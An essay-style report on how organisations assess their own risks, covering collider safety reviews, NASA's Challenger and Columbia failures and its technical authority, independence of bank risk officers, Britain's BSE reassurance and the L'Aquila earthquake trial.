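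Johnson mainly objects that the reasons for calling the collider safe kept changing while the conclusion did not. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that, under certain assumptions, the LHC might make one. The 2003 report said that a tiny black hole would quickly evaporate through Hawking radiation, a process that theory predicts but nobody has observed. A pioneer of the theory questioned it in 2004, and CERN commissioned more work. Johnson thinks this history could indicate that the research was aimed at a chosen result. He quotes John Ellis, first author of the 2008 report, who later called the reviews "a foregone conclusion". Ellis added that people were entitled to expect CERN to show that its arguments were valid.

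The changes also strengthened the safety case. Ellis and colleagues still expected black holes to evaporate, but their argument no longer depended on it. They calculated that cosmic rays striking the Earth had already produced about 100,000 times as many collisions as were planned for the LHC, at the same or higher energies. But black holes made by cosmic rays might move fast enough to pass straight through the Earth, while slower ones from the LHC could stay. The group therefore also used evidence from white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast ones and have survived.

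For strangelets, the 2008 group had data from RHIC. The particles produced there fitted a simple model in which strangelets, if they exist, would be rarer at the LHC than at RHIC. This filled an important gap. In 1999, Dar and colleagues had reported that their safety margin was about 53,000 times smaller for ALICE, their own laboratory's experiment, than for RHIC. That implies an upper limit of roughly 1 in 1,000 on the risk from ALICE over ten years, and they suggested improving the limits. Their candour suggests that people with a stake do not always hide unwelcome results, although the reassuring data came from running RHIC.

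CERN would have had trouble finding particle physicists with no connection to it. CERN says half the world's particle physicists come there for research, and Johnson describes the other half as their friends and acquaintances. Even Kent thanks CERN for financial support. But the mistakes he found in the RHIC reports were about probability and acceptable risk, and a statistician with no connection to particle physics could have found them.

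### The chance that the argument is wrong

A very small estimated risk is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg express this as a formula, in which X is the disaster and A means that the safety argument is sound:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a one in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is one in 10,000 if it is. The possibility of a flaw contributes 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or one in ten million, to the total risk. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a billion, so the total is about 100 times the argument's own figure. Refining that figure to one in a trillion would barely change the total, but cutting the chance of a flaw to one in 10,000 would reduce the total to about one in 90 million.

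Johnson gives two examples of experts missing flaws. In 2007 an LHC magnet exploded during a test because its designers had overlooked a simple balance of forces, and four engineering reviews had missed the mistake. Before NASA's Cassini spacecraft carried plutonium past the Earth in August 1999, NASA estimated the chance of an accident through software error at 3 in a trillion. Weeks after Cassini passed safely, NASA lost a Mars probe because some software used English units instead of metric ones.

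To use the formula, someone must estimate how likely the safety argument is to be flawed and how dangerous the experiment would be if it were. An organisation with a stake in the result can choose low figures for both. A second argument helps most if it doesn't share the first one's assumptions. Kent warns that the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC's safety were not fully independent, because the cosmic-ray argument also relied on theory.

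### Two teams and a judge

*Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (Kent, 2000) describes a way to look for such flaws, in which one team argues that the project is safe and another tries to find mistakes in its argument. Kent credited the method to another source and understood that analysts of large disasters often used it.

Kent took the second team's role a year after the first reports. He noted that the limits from the Moon would fail if only collisions between two gold-like nuclei made dangerous strangelets. He also questioned the claim that positively charged strangelets were harmless. Inside the Sun, pressure could overcome the repulsion between nuclei and let a strangelet grow. Something would have to carry the strangelet there, but people send spacecraft towards the Sun, and one might contain contaminated parts from a collider. Kent thought this risk small,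 but neither team had seriously considered it.

A team credited for finding flaws may never stop finding them. Jaffe and colleagues complained that "no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". Someone therefore has to decide which objections matter, and if the laboratory decides, it is still judging its own project.

In the United States, the government agency that funds a particle collider usually also regulates its safety. Congress allowed the Atomic Energy Commission to set its own safety rules in 1946. In 1974 it gave most regulation of commercial nuclear power to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, but the government's research programme, now under the Department of Energy, continued to regulate itself. A task force of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission later said that outside regulation would end an "inherent conflict of interest". The change would have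 given the commission more power, but it never happened.

Courts offer little more scrutiny. Johnson writes that people can sue the federal government only where it has consented. The law on injury claims excludes many policy decisions and provides compensation only after the harm, so it would be useless if a collider destroyed the Earth. The main law on government agencies deals mostly with how they regulate others. Wagner, the reader who had written to *Scientific American*, sued over RHIC in 1999 and 2000, but neither case led to a meaningful review of whether the risk was acceptable.

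Johnson contrasts this with the standards agencies apply to private companies. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Food and Drug Administration often act when the chance of killing a single person is one in a million. The Department of Energy started RHIC after a panel described an upper limit of 1 in 10,000 on the risk to everyone as comfortable. The contrast is a little unfair, since the panel relied mainly on theory and thought the real risk was far lower.

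He wants courts to review such projects without deferring to the agency. His evidence that agencies misjudge their own risks comes largely from economics and psychology, and is consistent with the biases researchers have measured in banks and auditors. It does not establish that judges would estimate the risks better, but a judge would not gain from the experiment's results or be appointed by the laboratory. By 2016, Brookhaven had run RHIC well beyond the planned ten years, started colliding copper and uranium, and greatly increased the number of collisions, all without a new safety assessment.

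## Whom the assessors report to: NASA, banks and internal audit

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Rubber rings sealed the joints between the booster sections, and the engineers feared that freezing weather would make the rings too stiff to hold back the hot gas. They recommended waiting until the temperature reached 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight.

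NASA's booster managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama attacked the recommendation, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then left the call to talk privately. One of them told Robert Lund, the vice-president for engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, agreed to recommend a launch. The engineers who had objected had no vote. *Challenger* broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people on board died.

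The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for President Reagan, concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. The engineers could reach NASA's decision-makers only through people responsible for the contract or the schedule. Marshall's managers did not pass the objection to the senior officials who made the final launch decision. The commission thought it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

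Nobody thought to invite a safety specialist to the teleconference about launching Challenger, held the night before the accident. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident, found that safety offices at Marshall and at the Kennedy Space Center worked under the organisations they were supposed to check. It recommended a new safety office whose head would report directly to the Administrator, who runs NASA.

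### From 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked people at NASA and its contractors how likely the shuttle was to fail. His *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* gives their estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew, from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers gave the very low ones. At 1 in 100,000, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

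He also collected four estimates of the chance that the main engines would fail.

| Who gave the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|
| An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, which made the engines | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA managers, to whom Marshall's engineers reported | 1 in 100,000 |

The lower estimates of risk came from the manufacturer and the programme's managers. Researchers later found the same pattern among banks that gained from low estimates. But NASA's managers also knew less about the engines than the engineers did, which may explain part of the gap. Some of their reasoning was bad too, such as the argument by NASA officials that because the shuttle carried people, the probability of success was necessarily close to 1. Feynman asked whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought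 to be.

NASA flew 135 shuttle missions and lost two shuttles. If the chance of loss had been 1 in 100,000 per flight, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. NASA modified the shuttle over the years, so no single figure applies to every flight, but the engineers' estimate was clearly much closer to the actual record.

### Safety staff who depended on the shuttle programme

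In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank of the shuttle *Columbia* during launch and hit its left wing. Engineers asked for photographs of the wing in orbit, but mission managers did not obtain them. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the shuttle broke up, killing its seven astronauts.

NASA created its headquarters safety office after *Challenger*. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that this office set policy and gave advice but did not run the safety work on the shuttle. The staff who did that work depended largely on the shuttle programme for their funding and lacked the means to carry out detailed analyses of their own. A safety officer who doubted the programme's conclusions therefore had to argue in a meeting against people who had more data and analysts and controlled the money.

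Safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam strike but did not raise independent questions. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years, and the board said NASA had come to accept the damage "without sufficient engineering justification". Warwick, who covered the board's findings for FlightGlobal, also reported that the shuttle's budget and workforce had shrunk by 40% in the 1990s.

The board recommended an independent technical authority, a group of engineers with power over the shuttle's technical requirements and no responsibility for its cost or schedule. According to the text that Spaceflight Now reproduced, only this authority could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly with something that does not meet a standard. It would also analyse risks, run the system for reporting hazards, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify for itself that a shuttle was ready to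 launch. Headquarters would fund it directly.

Two of these powers address what had happened with the foam. A programme that can waive its own standards can keep flying with a known fault, and one that decides what is anomalous can reclassify the fault as routine. Stephen Turcotte, a member of the board, said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted a separate safety organisation with authority over safety staff at every level, according to a summary of its report on Spaceflight Now. NASA's review of the lessons for the whole agency, known as the Diaz report, repeated the finding that NASA's safety and engineering organisations lacked authority and independence.

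### How NASA's technical authority works

NASA introduced its first version in 2005. The chief engineer at headquarters gave individual engineers "warrants", each granting authority over a particular system or technical field. For decisions made under a warrant, they answered to the chief engineer rather than to managers at the NASA centres where they worked. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator that year, soon replaced the warrants with a system that runs through the centres' own engineering departments and directors. This put the authority closer to the people with the expertise. But it was less separate from the programmes than the board had proposed, because it gave a role to centre directors, whose centres depend on large programmes for much of their work.

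Suppose an engineer thinks a valve on a new lander needs another test, and the project manager wants to skip it to keep the launch date. The project manager belongs to what NASA calls the programmatic line, which runs up through the programme to the head of a mission directorate, the division responsible for that kind of mission. NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* places the technical authorities in a separate institutional line. The three kinds are engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Engineering authority passes from the chief engineer at headquarters through the centre director and the centre's engineering management to an engineer assigned to the project.

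NASA pays the people who hold this authority from a budget that the project does not control, so the project manager can't respond to an unwelcome opinion by cutting the engineer's funding. The separation applies only to the people with formal authority. Many other engineers still charge their time to the project.

The two sides usually settle a dispute about a valve by discussion. If they can't, anyone on the team can raise a formal dissent, which NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) defines as a substantive disagreement important enough to need a timely decision from higher management. The technical authorities are responsible for guiding the dissent through the process.

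In NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, the engineer first tells the decision-maker that the dissent is formal. Where appropriate, the two sides then write a memorandum, a representative of each view approves it, and it goes to the next level of management. In the valve case, the programme manager and a more senior engineer would try to agree, and if they failed, the dispute would go up another level on each side. NASA's *General FAQs* says that if nobody below the Administrator can resolve the dispute, the Administrator decides.

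NASA's project-management rules allow a manager to proceed "at risk" while higher management considers a dissent, if the manager thinks this is in NASA's interest and tells the next level. If the dissent takes a week to resolve, the decision may therefore come too late to affect a launch planned for the next day. The rules are stricter when a decision leaves people in danger, requiring the technical authorities to agree that the risk is acceptable, the people who will take the risk to consent, and the manager to formally accept it.

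The project manager remains responsible for the project and has some influence over the engineer who checks it. NASA's *Technical Authority Process* explains that in some cases the manager has to agree to the engineer's appointment. The engineer may also manage systems engineering for the same project, provided the centre writes specific conditions into its plan. The engineer then judges a project that he or she helps to run, although NASA considers this compatible with the principle that people cannot grade their own work.

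An internal NASA review first recommended narrowing the scope of formal technical authority, but comments led to a change in the recommendation, according to *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018). The agency's Mission Support Council kept both the scope and the independent funding, according to that document and the *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan Decision Memo* (2018). In 2020 NASA renamed "dissenting opinion" to "formal dissent" and updated the process, according to the change log in *NPD 1000.0C* (2023).

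### Warnings from staff and the safety panel

In July 2025 NASA staff objected to budget cuts and other changes at the agency in a public letter to Sean Duffy, who was running NASA temporarily while also serving as Transportation Secretary. Flying's *NASA Personnel Warn of ‘Dire’ Consequences of Proposed Cuts* counted more than 280 current and former employees and outside experts behind the letter. Their concerns included suggested changes to technical authority, according to WTTW News' *In Scathing Letter, NASA Workers Rebuke ‘Rapid and Wasteful Changes’ at Agency* (2025). The letter shows that some staff thought technical authority was at risk, but not how many of NASA's thousands of other employees agreed. It also shows a limit of any internal appeal, because the Administrator has the final say on a dissent about the Administrator's own policy.

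The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel is outside that chain. Congress created it after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967, and it reports to both Congress and the Administrator. It cannot stop a flight. According to NASA's announcement, the panel's report for 2025 named technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with staffing, budgets, the way NASA buys spacecraft and the growing complexity of its missions. The panel set out four principles for technical authority, including independence from cost and schedule pressure (*NASA’s 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk*, Military & Aerospace Electronics, 2026).

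Formal independence is worth less if few people remain to exercise it. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported the panel's warning that cuts would reduce NASA's workforce to its smallest size since 1960, and that contracts that buy a service from a company made it less clear who was accountable for safety. Engineers who can't examine the inside of a contractor's spacecraft also have little evidence to support a dissent.

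NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so it had an interest in the success of Boeing's Starliner spacecraft as well as its safety. In June 2024 NASA and Boeing launched Starliner with its first two astronauts despite a helium leak they had found beforehand. Five thrusters failed as it approached the station. After weeks of debate, NASA decided that Starliner was not safe enough to bring the crew home, and they returned months later in a SpaceX capsule.

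NASA did not declare the flight a Type A mishap, its most serious category, until February 2026. According to *Two Top NASA Spaceflight Leaders Replaced*, the category applies when costs exceed $2 million, and Jared Isaacman, by then NASA's Administrator, said the costs were a hundred times that. The *Columbia* board had wanted people outside the programme to decide what counted as an anomaly. Twenty-three years later, the safety panel was still asking NASA to require timely declarations of mishaps and close calls.

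Investigators found that NASA's hands-off contract had limited what it knew about Starliner's development, and that the culture of its commercial crew programme "prioritized provider success over technical rigor", as quoted in Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026). In a letter quoted by *Boeing insists NASA criticism will reinforce efforts on Starliner* (2026), Isaacman called poor decision-making and leadership more troubling than the hardware faults. Roberto (2026), in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure*, saw many of the same obstacles to dissent that he and two colleagues had found in their research on *Columbia*. Still, NASA made the cautious decision to send Starliner home empty, so some doubts did reach the people in charge.

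In May 2026, Isaacman changed NASA's reporting lines so that the mission directorates would report directly to him (NASA, 2026). Centre directors would continue to report to the Associate Administrator, Amit Kshatriya, who also became chief engineer. In *A Message From Administrator Jared Isaacman*, Isaacman (2026) argued that the change would help Kshatriya stay objective because the missions no longer ran through his office, and that it was consistent with the *Columbia* board's conclusions. He also promised to fund the centres' essential skills independently of their current missions, which should make centre directors less reliant on any one programme.

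The change separates the chief engineer from the missions more clearly. But the people who run the missions now report directly to the Administrator, who is also the final judge of any dissent against them. Isaacman also asked the technical authorities to work towards NASA's goals with "rigorous impatience", although he said their pace should suit the risk of each mission. He ordered a review of how to strengthen the authorities while preserving their independence, with advice from the safety panel.

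The schedule will test this arrangement, because Isaacman is determined to land astronauts on the Moon before January 2029 (Smith, 2026, *NASA Safety Panel Concerned About Artemis IV, Future Access to LEO*). In October 2026 the panel praised many of his changes but said it would recommend that NASA re-examine the plan for the first landing, Artemis IV. NASA was requiring one uncrewed test landing and an engine restart, but no test of whether the lander could take off again and return to lunar orbit.

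### Three lines in a bank

There is only one NASA, so nobody can compare its accidents with those of a similar agency whose safety staff report to someone else. A rough comparison is possible among banks because there are many of them and they differ in whom their risk officers report to.

A common arrangement is the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's international body, set out in 2013 and revised in 2020. For the loan to the furniture maker, the first line is the loan officer and the business managers above her, who seek the customer's business and are responsible for the risk. The second line is the risk function, whose staff set limits on lending, check the estimates and challenge loans they consider too risky. The third line is internal audit, whose staff later examine whether the other two did their jobs. The auditors answer to the bank's board,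 normally through an audit committee of directors who do not manage the bank. Jonas Schuett has proposed the same model for AI companies.

The second line has the hardest position because its staff have to challenge a loan while the business still wants to make it, and both may report to the chief executive. Internal auditors, the third line, are more independent, but they usually review a loan after the bank has made it. A bank with all three lines can therefore still approve a bad loan if the chief executive overrules the second line and internal audit reports the mistake a year later.

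The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes international standards for banks, tried to strengthen the second line in its *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015). It said a large bank should have a chief risk officer who has no responsibility for earning revenue and is not also its finance chief or head of audit. The risk officer should have unimpeded access to the board or its risk committee, and be able to meet the directors without other executives present.

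The principles also say that the board or its risk committee should approve the risk officer's appointment, pay, budget and dismissal. If the bank removes the officer, it should announce this publicly and discuss the reasons with its supervisor. A chief executive who wants to remove a difficult risk officer then has to explain the decision to people outside management. The Basel Committee let the formal reporting line vary, so a risk officer may deal with the chief executive every day and still have these protections.

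These rules work only if somebody holds the post. Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023, had no chief risk officer for most of the previous year.

### Did banks with independent risk officers do better?

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, compared American banks during the 2007–2008 crisis. They recorded whether each bank had a chief risk officer and whether that person reported to the board or to the chief executive. They also measured the return to shareholders and the return on equity, which is profit as a share of the shareholders' money.

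Banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board did significantly better on both measures, which in that period mostly meant losing less. More familiar signs of good governance did not help in the same way. Board independence, for example, mostly had either no significant link to performance or a negative one. This suggests that directors independent of management may still miss a danger if nobody tells them about it.

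Shareholder returns are an indirect measure of how well a bank assesses risk. A bank with accurate estimates can lose money if it knowingly takes large risks, and one with poor estimates can do well if it happens to own few mortgages. The study also covers only one crisis, so it can't show whether the same banks earned less in good years because their risk officers had stopped profitable business.

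Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied risk itself over a longer period, following 72 large American bank holding companies (the parent companies of banks) from 1995 to 2010. They built an index of how strong each company's risk function was. A company scored higher if its chief risk officer was a senior executive, was among the five best-paid people in the company and was paid a lot relative to the chief executive. The index also included the experience of the board's risk committee and how often it met.

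Their main outcome was tail risk, which they measured as the average loss on a company's shares over the worst 5% of trading days in a year. Companies with a higher index in one year had lower tail risk in the next, other things being equal. Companies with stronger risk functions before the crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns during it.

The index combines the risk officer's status with the quality of the committee, so it can't isolate the effect of the reporting line. Pay relative to the chief executive is a clever measure of status, since it indicates how important the company considers the risk officer. But a high salary might also tie the officer more closely to the company's profits.

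Neither study establishes causation. Cautious directors may both appoint a powerful risk officer and avoid risky loans, in which case the bank would have been safe without the officer. Ellul and Yerramilli addressed this by comparing each company with itself over time, as Plosser and Santos did with banks, but that method does not rule out changes in a company's appetite for risk. A new chief executive who wants less risk may promote the risk officer and sell the riskiest assets in the same year. A convincing test would need banks that had to change their reporting lines for reasons unrelated to their appetite for risk.

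The two studies are still useful evidence because their results agree even though they measured different things. The results also fit the NASA investigations, which found that people who knew about a danger lacked an effective way to raise it with top management. The studies provide little evidence on whether the risk officers made better estimates or had more power to act on the same estimates.

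### Auditors who gave lower ratings to the board

An experiment can separate the effect of the reporting line from the effects of other differences between organisations. In *Internal audit reporting lines, fraud risk decomposition, and assessments of fraud risk*, Norman, Rose and Rose (2010) asked 172 experienced internal auditors to rate the risk of fraud in a case about a company. Some were to report to management and others to the audit committee. The researchers also varied how much fraud risk the case contained.

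The auditors gave lower risk ratings when they reported to the audit committee than when they reported to management. Most advice on independence implies the opposite, that auditors will be franker with the committee because its members have less reason than managers to hide fraud. The auditors saw a greater personal threat in telling the committee about a high risk, and this perceived threat accounted for the lower ratings.

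Auditors have reason to feel this threat. Managers who receive a high risk rating can quietly fix the weak control, whereas directors may order an investigation, call in outside lawyers or ask why nobody warned them earlier. If the suspicion turns out to be wrong, the auditor has embarrassed the managers in front of their superiors and still has to work with them. Those managers may also influence the auditor's budget or next job. A direct line to the directors therefore makes an alarming report riskier for the auditor without necessarily giving the auditor any protection.

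The auditors in this experiment were writing about an imaginary company. Auditors at a real company may know their committee well and trust it, which would reduce the threat. They may also have a stronger duty to report a real fraud than a hypothetical one. But the result seriously weakens the case that changing whom auditors report to is enough to make them independent, especially since the participants were experienced auditors rather than students.

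Directors may be no worse informed when auditors report to them directly, even though those auditors give lower risk ratings, because managers can withhold what auditors tell them. Suppose 100 companies have a serious risk of fraud. Auditors who report to management rate the risk as high in 80 of them, and managers pass on 40 of these warnings to the board. Auditors who report directly to the board rate the risk as high in only 60, but the board sees all 60 warnings. Direct reporting gives the board more warnings even though it makes auditors more timid. With these numbers, it would give the board fewer warnings only if managers passed on more than three-quarters of the warnings they received. The experiment did not measure what share managers pass on.

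The better remedy is to keep the reporting line but reduce the threat of retaliation. A board can take over decisions about the auditors' pay and dismissal, as the Basel principles recommend for risk officers, so that managers have less opportunity to retaliate. It can also meet the auditors regularly in private. If the head of audit sees the committee every month, one more meeting doesn't alert managers that something is wrong, and the directors learn how the auditor normally talks about risk. Auditors could give the committee a range or raise a concern before they have enough evidence for a formal rating.

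The same difficulty affects formal dissent at NASA. The engineer who wants another valve test has to tell the project manager, may have to agree on a memorandum with the other side, and then goes back to working on the lander with the same people. NASA forbids retribution and the law gives dissenters some protection, but a colleague can stop inviting someone to meetings without breaking any rule. A technical authority can help by taking up the concern as part of the job, so that the engineer doesn't have to take it to the Administrator alone.

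## When scientific advice becomes public reassurance: BSE and L'Aquila

The engineers' doubts about *Challenger* never reached the officials who decided to launch. In Britain three years later, scientists put a warning about BSE, a new cattle disease, in a published report. Ministers read the warning, but the public heard less and less of it. The scientists did not work for the ministry that had asked for their advice, so having a different employer and writing an honest report were not enough to keep the warning in public view.

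### A ministry with two jobs

In late 1986 British government vets identified bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), a fatal disease that leaves tiny holes in the brains of cattle. Cattle caught it from feed containing the ground-up remains of other cattle. Infected animals typically looked healthy for about five years, so farmers unknowingly sold many of them for food.

The Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food promoted British farming and shared responsibility for protecting the people who ate British farm products. A public warning about beef would help protect consumers but harm the industry. In the first half of 1987 the ministry restricted what its vets could publish about BSE, partly because it worried about exports.

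In 1988 the government asked four scientists, led by the Oxford zoologist Sir Richard Southwood, to advise on BSE and any danger to people. They concluded in Southwood (1989), *Report of the Working Party on Bovine Spongiform Encephalopathy*, that BSE was most unlikely to affect human health. They added that if they were wrong, the implications would be "extremely serious".

The government's first summary for Parliament, printed in Hansard, the official record of debates, included the reasoning. Sheep in Britain had suffered from a related disease, scrapie, for over 200 years, and there was no evidence that people had ever caught it. Cattle would therefore probably be a "dead-end host", meaning the disease would spread no further. The summary kept the warning but changed "extremely serious" to "serious".

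The scientists had almost no direct evidence about BSE in people, so their conclusion depended on BSE behaving like scrapie. If it didn't, two centuries of people safely eating mutton would not be evidence that beef was safe. They warned readers that the whole argument might be wrong, a possibility that Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg later expressed as a formula. A reader who saw only "most unlikely" would miss the warning.

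### The warning drops out

In April 1989 the opposition MP Ron Davies asked about the danger of eating cattle that were incubating BSE but did not yet look ill. The question mattered because the government was already destroying animals with visible symptoms. Donald Thompson, a junior agriculture minister, replied that the Southwood report had found it most unlikely that BSE would have any implications for human health. In his reply he did not warn that the scientists might be wrong, or give a separate estimate for the animals Davies had asked about (Hansard, 1989).

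The epidemiologist Roy Anderson and colleagues estimated in *Transmission dynamics and epidemiology of BSE in British cattle* (1996) that people had eaten meat from about 446,000 infected cattle by the end of 1989, and from another 283,000 by the end of 1995.

In June 1989 the agriculture minister, John MacGregor, announced a ban on using certain cattle organs, such as the brain and spinal cord, in human food. Southwood's group had recommended keeping these organs out of baby food only. MacGregor went further, but he called the ban "a matter of extreme prudence" and repeated that his advisers regarded the risk as remote (Hansard, 1989). The people carrying out the ban heard this too, and a slaughterhouse worker who believes that a rule guards against almost nothing has little reason to remove every scrap of spinal cord. In 1995 inspectors found pieces still attached to carcasses.

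The public statements grew more confident. In May 1990, after vets had found a similar disease in a pet cat, the chief medical officer, Sir Donald Acheson, said that everyone could eat beef safely, including children and hospital patients. John Gummer, who had succeeded MacGregor, offered his four-year-old daughter a beefburger on camera. Southwood's group had called the risk remote, but Acheson's statement left it out altogether and was true only if slaughterhouses obeyed the ban.

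On 20 March 1996 the health secretary, Stephen Dorrell, told Parliament that ten people had a new form of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disorder. The government's scientific advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to BSE before the 1989 ban. A week later the European Union banned exports of British beef. The new form of the disease has since killed 178 people in Britain.

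### What the Phillips Inquiry found

The official BSE Inquiry (2000), led by the judge Lord Phillips, found that the government had not lied to the public about BSE. Ministers and officials believed the risk to people was remote and feared that speaking frankly would cause a panic. The inquiry's members called the campaign of reassurance a mistake and described its approach as "sedation", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Britain Minimized ‘Mad Cow’ Illness, Report Says*.

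They also explained that the caveat got lost as ministers and officials spent years citing Southwood's provisional opinion as established scientific fact. His group's independence made this easier, because ministers sounded more believable quoting outside scientists than giving their own views. According to a passage quoted by The Independent, many of those involved could see objectively that BSE might be dangerous, but "in their heart of hearts they felt that it would never happen".

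That resembles the unconscious bias that Moore and colleagues found in auditors more than it resembles a cover-up. But the inquiry members had to judge sincerity years later, from documents and from witnesses who had good reason to say they had believed their own statements.

It is harder to tell whether the ministry's loyalty to farmers caused the bias. Phillips and his colleagues concluded that the ministry did not have a policy of favouring producers over consumers. Southwood wrote in *'Too secret...too late'* that the ministry was too optimistic and too inclined to take a soft line with industry, which led to secrecy, delay and over-optimistic readings of scientific advice. He had his own reputation to defend, because the inquiry had also criticised his report. The two views are compatible, because officials who spend their careers working with farmers may favour them without a policy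 of doing so.

Scientists softened some of their advice before it reached a minister. Southwood told *New Scientist* in 1996 that his group had considered a wider ban on cattle brains in food, but had thought the ministry would not accept it. The group adjusted its recommendation to suit the ministry, although nobody had ordered it to. The inquiry found that later advisers had repeatedly softened their assessments to avoid alarming the public and, according to The Independent, recommended that they stop. Advisers who do this are taking on the minister's job, and the minister may then soften the assessment again.

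### A meeting to calm L'Aquila

In late 2008, small earthquakes began to shake the area around L'Aquila, an old city in central Italy. Giampaolo Giuliani, a laboratory technician, alarmed residents by predicting a large earthquake from radon gas measurements, a method seismologists did not accept. On 30 March 2009, a magnitude 4.1 earthquake hit the city. The same day, Guido Bertolaso, who ran Italy's Civil Protection Department, called experts to a meeting in the city on 31 March.

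The department said in a press release that the meeting's purpose was to give local people all the available information on the tremors, and that it had raised no alarm, according to Blitz Quotidiano, an Italian news site. But in a phone call to Daniela Stati, the regional official for civil protection, Bertolaso called the meeting a "media operation" and said he had ordered it to silence "any imbecile" at once and calm speculation and worries. Blitz Quotidiano reported his remarks from a recording that became public in 2012.

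Bertolaso also told Stati that the experts would say a hundred magnitude 4 shocks were better than silence, because the shocks released energy and so the damaging one would never come. He had therefore decided the conclusion before the assessors met. At Brookhaven, Marburger had asked his panel to compile arguments about safety, but he left the physicists to supply those arguments.

Physics Today's *Italian official who managed earthquake risk study to stand trial* lists the panel's members as three seismologists, two earthquake engineers, a volcanologist and Bertolaso's deputy, Bernardo De Bernardinis. They met for about an hour. According to the minutes, Enzo Boschi, head of the national institute for geophysics, said a large earthquake like that of 1703 was unlikely in the short term but could not be ruled out. The participants did not sign the minutes until 6 April, after the earthquake.

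Before the meeting, De Bernardinis told a television interviewer that scientists had assured him there was no danger, because the tremors were continually discharging energy. When the interviewer asked whether people should relax over a glass of wine, he agreed and recommended a Montepulciano. The interview aired after the meeting, so viewers could easily take it for the experts' verdict. Blitz Quotidiano later attributed a very similar statement, that the slow discharge of energy pointed to small and harmless shocks, to the commission's members as a group.

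The argument that small shocks make a large earthquake less likely by releasing energy is wrong. Each whole step in magnitude means about 32 times as much energy, so an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 releases about 2,000 times as much as one of magnitude 4.1, and a few hundred small shocks can't discharge that much. Most swarms of small earthquakes die out harmlessly, but while they last they raise the chance of a large one. Both "nobody can predict an earthquake" and "there is no danger" could sound like an answer to Giuliani, but only the first was true.

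At 3.32 in the morning on 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 struck L'Aquila and killed 309 people. Many local families customarily went outside after a strong shock and stayed there. Two noticeable shocks had occurred earlier that night, and relatives later testified that some of the dead had stayed indoors because of the reassurance.

Without predicting anything, experts could have said accurately that the swarm would probably fade, that a destructive earthquake had temporarily become somewhat more likely, and that people in old stone houses should go outside if they felt a strong shock. This advice would have had few drawbacks, but it would not have served the purpose that Bertolaso described to Stati.

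### What the courts decided

Prosecutors charged all seven participants with manslaughter, alleging that they had analysed the risk poorly and given misleading information. Many foreign scientists thought that Italy was punishing experts for failing to predict an earthquake, and Alexander (2014), in *Communicating earthquake risk to the public*, calls the case one of the most misunderstood developments in recent disaster science. The trial court (Tribunale di L'Aquila, 2012) described the accusation as joint negligence, so the scientists had to answer for the public reassurance along with the official who gave it.

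| Court | Six scientists and engineers | De Bernardinis |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, October 2012 | Guilty, six years in prison each | Guilty, six years in prison |
| Appeal court, November 2014 | Acquitted | Guilty, reduced to two years, suspended |
| Court of Cassation, November 2015 | Acquittals upheld | Conviction upheld |

Marco Billi, the trial judge, gave his reasons in 940 pages. He called the defendants' statements about the risk vague, generic and ineffective, according to Blitz Quotidiano, and held that a proper analysis could have saved lives. He treated the interview as the commission's own message because its content matched the minutes. A retired Californian seismologist had testified in support of the prosecution that the experts knew about the high risk in the area and failed to advise residents, according to Scientific American's *California Seismologist Testifies against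 Scientists in Italy Quake Manslaughter Trial*.

The appeal judges found only the spokesman, De Bernardinis, at fault. They held that the meeting was not a formal session of the commission, that the scientists were responsible for the quality of their science, and that the department was responsible for informing the public. De Bernardinis had made the scientifically unsound energy argument on television before he heard the experts. The prosecutor Romolo Como complained that the ruling put all the blame on the Civil Protection Department, Blitz Quotidiano reported. Italy's highest court upheld the ruling, which Physics Today's *Italian scientists acquitted in L'Aquila earthquake case* (2015) summarised for scientists abroad.

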